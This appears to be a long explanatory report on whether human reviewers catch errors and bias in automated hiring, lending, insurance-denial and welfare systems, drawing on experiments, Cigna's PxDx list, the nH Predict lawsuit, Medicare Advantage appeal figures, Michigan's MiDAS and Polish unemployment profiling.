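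The four candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the advice did not pick a worse one. They may have used it to break a tie, which is reasonable when they had no grounds to distrust it. That makes the result less alarming as a finding about human judgment, but it matters almost as much to employers. A company with 10,000 applications for 100 places will have many applicants who are hard to separate, and if recruiters let a biased tool settle all those ties, almost all of its bias will carry over to the shortlist.

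Each participant also saw severely biased advice only once, and two white names on one list are weak evidence of bias. A recruiter who handles hundreds of vacancies might notice a pattern. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious.

People who doubted the AI's advice could still be influenced by it. When the AI had recommended only non-white candidates for a well-paid job, participants who later called the recommendations poor quality were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than people who had seen no advice.

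The experiment has other limits. The participants were online workers paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and most were not experienced recruiters. The researchers dropped 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of a mistake in the advice they had shown. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand chose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often. None of the individual comparisons behind this result was statistically significant, though the university presents it as a hopeful sign for training.

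### Professionals who largely ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a similar experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

The applicants were real people, 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers. They had also received a small sum from a lender, seen it triple, and decided how much to send back. The human resources professionals chose whom to "hire" for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had actually done, so in this experiment a choice could be right or wrong.

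Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of AI it came from, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

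Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as much as the fair one, though they followed neither very much. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this result. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that overseers were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the system was programmed for fairness. Another EU Policy Lab article (2024) reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both are accurate, but someone who read only the 2025 article could easily conclude that recruiters usually followed discriminatory advice.

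Even this weak influence changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who saw the fair AI's recommendations did not, while those who saw the generic AI's recommendations discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI didn't remove the professionals' nationality bias.

Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call their failure to do so algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. However, the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on, so the software might do less well with new people.

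In the researchers' own checks, the generic AI was 91% accurate for hiring, compared with 85% for the fair one. An employer can't lawfully turn a woman down because taking her sex into account improves the forecast. Recommendations can therefore be accurate on average and still include some that a reviewer should reject, but a reviewer paid only for accuracy has no reason to reject them.

It isn't obvious why the professionals resisted advice that the Washington participants accepted. The professionals had more experience and were choosing between applicants who really differed. They had also stated their own preferences before seeing any advice, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

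### Wrong advice, right advice and unequal trust

A reviewer can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. She can also trust the software more for some groups than for others, even if it treats them alike. For instance, she might overrule its rejections of men more often than its rejections of women.

These failures can produce the same override rate. Suppose software assesses 50 men and 50 women and makes ten mistakes, rejecting five qualified men and five qualified women. Three reviewers each check all 100 results and change ten of them.

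| Reviewer | Wrong results she corrects | Right results she changes | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 10% | 4 |
| Beth | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% | 18 |
| Carol | 5 of 10, all men | 5 of 90, all men | 10% | 10 |

Anna more than halves the number of mistakes. Beth nearly doubles it, so the applicants as a group would have been better off without her. Carol advances every qualified man the software rejected, but she also advances five unqualified men and leaves all five qualified women rejected. She ends with as many mistakes as the software made, so an audit that measured only overall accuracy would show no harm.

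In the Washington experiment, some participants said afterwards that the AI recommendations hadn't been important to them. When severely biased recommendations agreed with common stereotypes about race and status, participants' choices moved by only about 4 percentage points on average compared with choices made without advice. When the recommendations went against the stereotypes, choices moved by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues compared these only in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that how much people rely on advice can depend on whom it favours.

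In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals favoured the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred. They did so to the same extent with and without an AI, so the software neither weakened nor strengthened the effect of their preferences. Because of these preferences, some decisions that appeared to follow the AI only coincided with its recommendations. A recruiter who prefers Germans will often choose the same applicants as an AI that favours Germans, even if she ignores it.

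### Better software and less careful recruiters

Reviewers may also check less when the software is good. Dell'Acqua models this formally in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Attention takes effort, and a recruiter gains less from it the more often the software is right. Past some point, a better tool could produce worse decisions overall.

A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions if recruiters stop checking its recommendations. In a hypothetical example, a tool is right about 80 applicants in 100, and a recruiter who doesn't trust it corrects half of its 20 mistakes without adding any, so together they get 90 right. If the employer then buys a tool that is right about 88 and the recruiter stops checking, the total falls to 88.

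Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 CVs for a software engineering job. According to Harvard's summary, he assigned them at random to different conditions, and those with lower-quality AI were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, add that experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better AI.

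If an AI tool judges applicants better than a recruiter does, a recruiter who simply accepts its answers may do better than one who thinks hard and interferes. Less effort makes decisions worse only if the effort would have caught more mistakes than it caused. Yet people often retell the experiment as proof that good AI makes recruiters lazy and their decisions worse. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes one such account, from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, and asks in his title whether it might be better when the human is asleep.

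The recruiters in this experiment judged applicants' mathematical ability, and the applications came, according to Collins, from an international test of adult skills. This gave Dell'Acqua a known right answer, which employers rarely have. The task also left out most of what recruiters usually claim to be good at, such as judging whether an unusual career has prepared someone for the job.

Later work hasn't settled how common the problem is. The Washington participants followed advice closely without any evidence that it was good, and the European professionals ignored advice that would have earned them more, so neither group based its trust on how good the software was.

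### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied real hiring decisions at 15 companies that employed low-skilled service workers. The companies had introduced a job test that rated applicants, but managers could hire against its recommendations, and some did so far more often than others. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires on average, as measured by how long the new workers stayed.

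Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they had information the test didn't capture, their exceptions should have improved the results. This finding is the strongest reason to be wary of laws that treat reversals as evidence of good review, as Colorado's August draft did.

The managers weren't assigned at random, though, and those who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways, such as running a less pleasant workplace. Length of service is also a narrow measure of a good hire. And these managers acted on their own impressions, whereas a reviewer might overturn a rejection because the applicant has sent proof that her employment record was wrong. The study gives no reason to expect the reviewer's decisions to be worse in such cases.

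In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants, rather than loan officers, to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, with help from a risk score. The participants couldn't judge how accurate the score was or how accurate they were themselves. They didn't rely on the score more when it performed better, and they used it in biased ways. Five years later, bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study also failed to distinguish between two kinds of advice, even though the researchers had told them the difference.

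A later experiment by Green and Chen is more relevant to the borrower who scored 670 after an illness. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), they had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and awarding government loans. In the loan setting, participants had to weigh the risk of default against the good the loan would do. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions, but it also made them give risk more weight and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A loan officer who sees 670 at the top of the borrower's file might also become more cautious, and the hospital letter would then have to outweigh that added caution. This can happen even when the score is accurate, so counting the reviewer's prediction errors wouldn't reveal it.

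### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, and found a more encouraging result. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 an algorithm has first shown them 100 suggestions, which they can look at or skip before searching on their own.

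The measure of gender balance was the rate at which women in the database were chosen divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

| Who chose | Balance |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top suggestions, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |

The people the recruiters contacted from the algorithm's list were more balanced as a group than its top suggestions, with a balance of 0.79 compared with about 0.70. When the recruiters then did their own searches, the balance reached 0.88. In each condition, the group they contacted was more balanced than the group whose details they had only seen on screen. Kaya and Bogers think paying closer attention to candidates led to fairer choices.

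So people can correct a biased recommendation in real work. It is less certain that recruiters who use the algorithm do better than recruiters alone, because recruiters chose when to look at its list, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry. In the researchers' figures, the algorithm's top suggestions scored 0.71 on vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.70 over all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 on the ones they skipped. Much of the combined method's advantage may therefore come from the kind of vacancy for which recruiters looked at the list.

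The measure also compares women with everyone in the database, whether or not they were suited to the job. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired, so the measure can show balance but not accuracy. Choosing a more balanced group didn't seem to do much harm, since candidates were no less likely to respond positively. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

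It probably helped that Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender and let recruiters search beyond the algorithm's suggestions. Recruiters who see only a shortlist can't add a woman whom the software left out. Jobindex's recruiters were also looking for people to invite, whereas a reviewer of refused applications has to reopen decisions the company has already made.

### Whether expertise helps

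Most of the alarming results come from experiments on people with little at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments, many in medicine, on people using AI to analyse data. Nine found automation bias and four did not.

Five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earn more by finishing quickly. Others gave experts a task unrelated to their jobs. Three found the bias among experts doing realistic work, but the evidence was much weaker. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. The review's breakdown of the nine studies that found the bias adds up to ten, so its counts are approximate, but the pattern is fairly clear.

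This is a good reason not to apply the Washington figure directly to professional recruiters, since its participants were also online workers. But weaker automation bias doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. The European professionals resisted the software's advice and still made worse choices than if they had followed it, and the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study were doing their actual jobs.

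Expertise may also help least in the cases that most need review. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when a case is uncertain or the evidence conflicts. When an applicant is clearly excellent or hopeless, reviewers can often decide without looking at the recommendation. A loan officer is most tempted to follow the score in less clear cases, such as a borrower ten points below the cut-off who missed payments during an illness and has had a good record since.

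### From an experiment to an appeal

None of these studies examined the review that Colorado will require, in which a paid employee reconsiders a refusal at the applicant's request. The participants chose between new applications, and no applicant told them what had gone wrong. A letter explaining a career break could make a reviewer much more willing to overrule the software. But it might have little effect, because the reviewer would also know that the company had already refused the applicant, and perhaps that a colleague had approved the refusal.

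People who appeal are also not a random sample of those refused. Suppose software is wrong in 5% of all its refusals but in 30% of those that people contest, because applicants can often tell when something in their record is false. A reviewer who agrees with the software 95% of the time might be about right on refusals in general but far too deferential on appeals. An experiment that draws its cases at random can't show whether reviewers defer less on appeals.

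Pressure from an employer is even harder to reproduce. A participant who overrules simulated advice doesn't annoy her manager, delay a hire or expose her company to a lawsuit. The closest evidence comes from interviews that Gaudeul and colleagues held with 13 of the professionals after their experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A sample of 13 volunteers can't show how common this is, but reviewers who handle appeals face the same conflict.

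The professionals also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Real reviewers have the same problem, and practice without feedback may make them more confident but not more accurate. A half-hour experiment doesn't show how this affects them over several years. The evidence from Jobindex covers 27 months, during which the balance of the combined method improved. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. But the algorithm's suggestions also became slightly more balanced over that period without retraining, so the people in the database had probably changed too.

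The evidence on lending is even more limited. The Joint Research Centre's bankers lent play money worth a few euros, and Green and Chen's participants weren't bankers. Neither experiment shows how often a loan officer with a real file, a real policy and a borrower's explanation would approve a loan despite a failing score.

### Explanations and written reasons

The EU AI Act and Colorado's 2026 law both assume that reviewers do better when they understand the software's output. An explanation can cover why the software scored a particular applicant low, or how the model generally works and where it tends to fail. Researchers have mostly tested whether such explanations help people spot mistakes, with disappointing results.

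*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, people accepted the AI's advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate, which suggests that an explanation can make a recommendation look well founded even when it isn't. In the other, explanations beyond a statement of the AI's confidence had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate.

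The Joint Research Centre's experiment also included explanations. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so professionals with the generic AI could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". Despite this clear evidence of discrimination, professionals followed that AI as much as the fair one. There was no group without explanations, so they may have helped a little, but they weren't enough to make professionals follow the generic AI less than the fair one.

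Ziadeh and Knoche found mixed results for general information about how a model works. In some studies it improved people's understanding and stopped them from trusting the model too much, and in others it only added to their workload. It seems to help most when people have to make a prediction from a table of figures, as loan officers do, and least when they can judge the original text themselves. That would make it more useful for a credit score than for a short CV.

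Daish and colleagues tested a chart warning people that the AI might be biased against an ethnic group. Forty-eight people without professional experience decided whether to grant parole, once alone, once with AI advice, and once with both the advice and the chart. With the chart, they showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But the researchers had balanced the AI's advice in advance, and adding the chart to that advice made only a marginal difference. The researchers also generated the warnings at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can use an accurate warning to reject biased advice.

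Language models can now write a paragraph of reasons for each recommendation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes hiring tools that set out the evidence for each of an employer's criteria. None of the hiring and lending experiments described here tested such reasons, and the Washington researchers simulated a language model's choices without them. Reviewers may find a fluent paragraph more convincing than a number, but the paragraph may not describe how the tool arrived at the score.

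A written explanation of the AI's recommendation could still be useful if it sends the reviewer back to the evidence. For example, she can check the CV if she reads that an applicant has no recent bookkeeping experience. She cannot check a claim that he "may not adapt well to the team" in the same way, but she could still copy it into the written justification that a law like Colorado's may require of her.

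## Doctors who sign insurance denials

Unlike most of these experiments, health insurers use reviewers who are qualified professionals with the authority to overrule the software. In many American states, one of the insurer's own doctors, usually called a medical director, must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds.

Traditionally, a nurse screens the claim, then the medical director reads the file. Software can replace most of that work by comparing the claim with a rule or a prediction. If they don't match, the medical director receives a denial that needs only a signature. She can still open the patient's file, but doing so uses up some of the time the software was meant to save.

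### Cigna's list

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, described how this worked at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, had listed the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If a doctor ordered a test that wasn't listed for the patient's illness, the system refused payment and sent the denial to a medical director to sign. Cigna called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It was a matching rule written by people, not a model trained on past claims.

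Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal Cigna documents. One spreadsheet had a column headed "PxDx" with the number of cases each medical director had handled, and former Cigna doctors said that these numbers were denials. One of them said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

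The article doesn't show the calculation behind the 1.2-second figure, but the spreadsheet allows a rough check. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. If she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they never denied anyone care. When the reporters asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but declined to elaborate.

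The same list could speed up some payments and block others, so Cigna's account of its purpose may be true, if incomplete. Nobody outside the company knows how many claims PxDx approved, and 300,000 denials would be a much smaller share of the total if it approved 30 million claims than if it approved one million. But this doesn't answer the complaint that doctors signed the denials without reading the files. Muney himself said that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

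Muney argued in defence of the list that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reading every file would add expense and require many more doctors. The costs support his second point. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so refusing this test would save money only if doctors read hardly any of the files.

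His first point depends on the list being right for every patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor had apparently looked at the records and still made a poor decision, so reading the records is necessary for a real review but doesn't guarantee a good one.

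### A prediction of how long a patient needs care

A medical director can check a PxDx denial against a written list. A prediction is harder to check, because she has to decide whether this patient differs from the earlier patients whose data it is based on.

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that handles requests for care after a hospital stay. It is at the centre of a lawsuit over Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, which is the federal health insurance for older Americans. Patients and the families of patients who have died are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they describe a tool that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long the patient should stay in care and when they should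 leave.

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth stops paying at about that date, whatever the patient's own doctors advise. Citing reporting by the health news site STAT, they allege that the company told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. If that target applied to each patient, a predicted stay of 17 days would leave about four hours of leeway, so it more plausibly applied to an average. Staff would still be under pressure, because they would have to offset every stay that ran over with one that ended early.

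UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training and who individually review the patient's clinical information. The company calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps people plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations about the 1% target, the discipline and the error rate.

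Letting coordinators approve but not deny is a sensible safeguard, since a wrong prediction can't become a denial without a doctor. But a prediction can still influence which patients a coordinator refers. If she questions a stay only because it has passed the predicted date, the medical director sees mostly patients whom the tool has marked as staying too long. He may examine each case carefully and still never see the patients whose predicted stay was too long. The plaintiffs also allege that the company made its doctors follow the prediction, which would leave them no real authority.

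### What the Minnesota court has to decide

In February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving those for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) quotes the judge as saying the question is whether the company kept that promise.

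UnitedHealth wins on a narrow reading if a physician signed every denial, but under a broader reading, a physician who had to follow the software didn't make the decision. The Amsterdam court faced a similar choice with Uber's risk team and looked for evidence of what its members had done.

The plaintiffs are now getting some of that evidence. In September 2025 the court refused to let UnitedHealth begin with a narrow search of documents about the named patients, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order covers details of the medical directors and coordinators involved in 300 denials,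 according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. These details could reveal much more about the reviews than the company's description of its procedure does.

On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company wanted to answer the plaintiffs' claim that they overpaid for their insurance by arguing that courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. As of early September the court had not certified a class, and none of these rulings decides whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment.

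### How many denials are wrong

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on their belief that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

The best recent figures for Medicare Advantage concern prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

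The appeals provide no direct evidence about the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged, so they don't show that about 80% of all denials were wrong. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the error rate for all denials would depend almost entirely on how many of the unchallenged ones were wrong.

| Share of unchallenged denials that were wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
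|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| All | 98% |

The overall error rate equals the success rate on appeal only if unchallenged denials are wrong as often as challenged ones, which is doubtful. Doctors are more likely to spend time on an appeal they expect to win, which would make the unchallenged denials better founded. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to go through an appeals process that can have five stages. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth counts on this, and that it quickly asks for new medical records after a patient wins to start the process again. The company denies both allegations.

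In a 2023 letter to Cigna, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a House committee, made much the same argument as the plaintiffs, according to ProPublica. She cited a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorisations and suggested that, if Cigna's commercial plans were similar, PxDx was making people pay for care their insurance should cover. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so even a reliable reversal rate would not have shown whether the other 95% of denials were correct.

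The software also contributes to approvals, so even a correct error rate for denials would not be the software's overall error rate. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. If all of those denials had been wrong and all of the approvals right, naviHealth would have been wrong on 14% of requests. That is far below 90%, though it would still be terrible for the patients refused.

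### What a reversal means

The inspector general's figures still make the denials hard to defend. The 19 companies in the inspector general's study cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the nursing-facility denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those, including 97% of the appealed denials by naviHealth. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own.

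AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored the reasons for the denials. According to Connole, AHIP said that a doctor's office often leaves out a document and supplies it on appeal. This is a fair objection to calling every reversal a mistake, because a reviewer can be right to refuse a request on the evidence in front of her. It is a weaker defence of the process, because if missing documents explain most of the reversals, medical directors were refusing frail patients admission without necessary evidence that someone could have requested.

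Insurers may also reverse a sound denial to avoid an outside review. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that a reversal by that reviewer lowers the plan's public quality rating, so an insurer may prefer to reverse the denial itself.

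Figures for 2025 fit that explanation. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Neither Medicaid nor marketplace plans have the automatic outside review. The 67% figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so the fall from 80.7% doesn't necessarily mean that first decisions improved. The insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

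Outcomes also vary by type of care. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation, but reversed only 36% and 43% of the denials that people appealed. These percentages don't show whether the first decisions were sounder or the appeal reviewers stricter. Finding out would require independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

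Even a successful appeal may come too late to undo the harm to a patient. The first denial delayed care by five or six days on average, and a stroke patient might spend those days in a hospital bed instead of starting rehabilitation.

### Who signs, and what they have read

Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials under laws that already required a doctor's review. California regulations called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim, and Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica he found it hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would comply. Maryland's regulator said medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble meeting the state's requirement to be objective and flexible. Some Cigna executives had also worried about compliance, but the company's lawyers approved the system.

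California has since made the duty more explicit. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as artificial intelligence, so an insurer can't avoid it by using a simple matching list like PxDx. It also bars insurers from using tools that base their conclusions solely on data about a group of patients, as the plaintiffs allege nH Predict does.

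SB 1120 governs both who signs a denial and what evidence it must be based on. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have considered 50 medical histories. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds could claim to have considered it.

Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This describes a real review well, but a doctor who always agrees with the software can say that she reached the same view herself. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The word "partly" could make this ban broader than either of the other laws, though an insurer would probably argue that a tool that only selects cases for a doctor to examine plays no part in the denial.

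These laws would not have helped most of the patients counted in this section's figures, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions exempts most health insurers.

A fixed minimum time would be a crude rule, since a doctor can settle a duplicate claim in seconds but may need an hour for a complicated one. A regulator could learn more from an insurer's own records of how many denials each doctor signed and which files the doctor opened before signing. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

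## Caseworkers and automated scores in public services

Public agencies also ask staff to check the output of software that assesses people, and researchers and auditors have examined three such systems in some detail. Michigan used one to accuse unemployed people of fraud, Poland used one to decide what help unemployed people could apply for, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses one to score calls about possible child neglect.

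All three systems predate current AI. Michigan's compared records, Poland's added up points from a questionnaire, and Allegheny's is a statistical model trained on the county's past cases. *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* (Tuite, 2026) describes employment services as moving increasingly towards large language models. These models will make different mistakes, but the clerks who have to catch them will probably have much the same caseloads and managers.

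### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan began processing unemployment claims with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system made fraud findings without human backup, on cases going back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology. Some innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars. A state audit found that the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

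Many of the accusations came from an error in calculating weekly wages. Employers reported a worker's total pay for the quarter, and the agency averaged it across all the weeks in that quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden eight weeks of wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

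Michigan first reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings of unemployment fraud and decided that 20,965 of them were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a larger review.

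| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but the cases they received may have had better evidence of fraud to begin with. There is no sign that the agency chose at random which cases to refer.

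The figures also leave out any accusations that investigators dropped, because the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty. If investigators started with the same mix of accusations as the computer, 850 of every 1,000 would have been false. To reach a reversal rate of 44%, they would have had to drop about 732 of those 850 and keep all 150 sound ones. That is hard to believe, given how many of their findings rested on averaged wages.

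By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases that had involved staff to some degree, and it reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging. The other reversals made up about 13% of the cases reviewed. Staff involvement evidently did little to stop an error in the agency's method.

A reversal doesn't prove that the accusation was baseless, either. The agency reversed averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. It also said that most people whose findings it reversed in the final review had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud. The agency was also checking its own work, and its review excluded the 4,955 cases that people had already taken through the appeals process.

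It isn't clear how much the staff did. In May the agency counted about 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement". By August the total number of cases had grown, but the agency counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and had trained staff make them instead. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace the MiDAS computer system.

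### Unemployed people in three categories

Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, which scored each answer and personal detail from 0 to 8. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The possible answers were fixed in advance. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22.

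About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be in this group, which reduced their chances of getting help.

Job centre clerks could change the profile that the computer assigned, but they were reluctant to. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to study why. Automation bias is a poor explanation, because the clerks were critical of the algorithm. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

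Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska look instead at the clerks' circumstances, including an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, managers, working conditions and responsibility for the decision. In a 2014 report, the ministry also analysed why clerks changed profiles. A clerk's superiors could therefore count and question the changes she made, but probably paid no attention when she accepted a profile.

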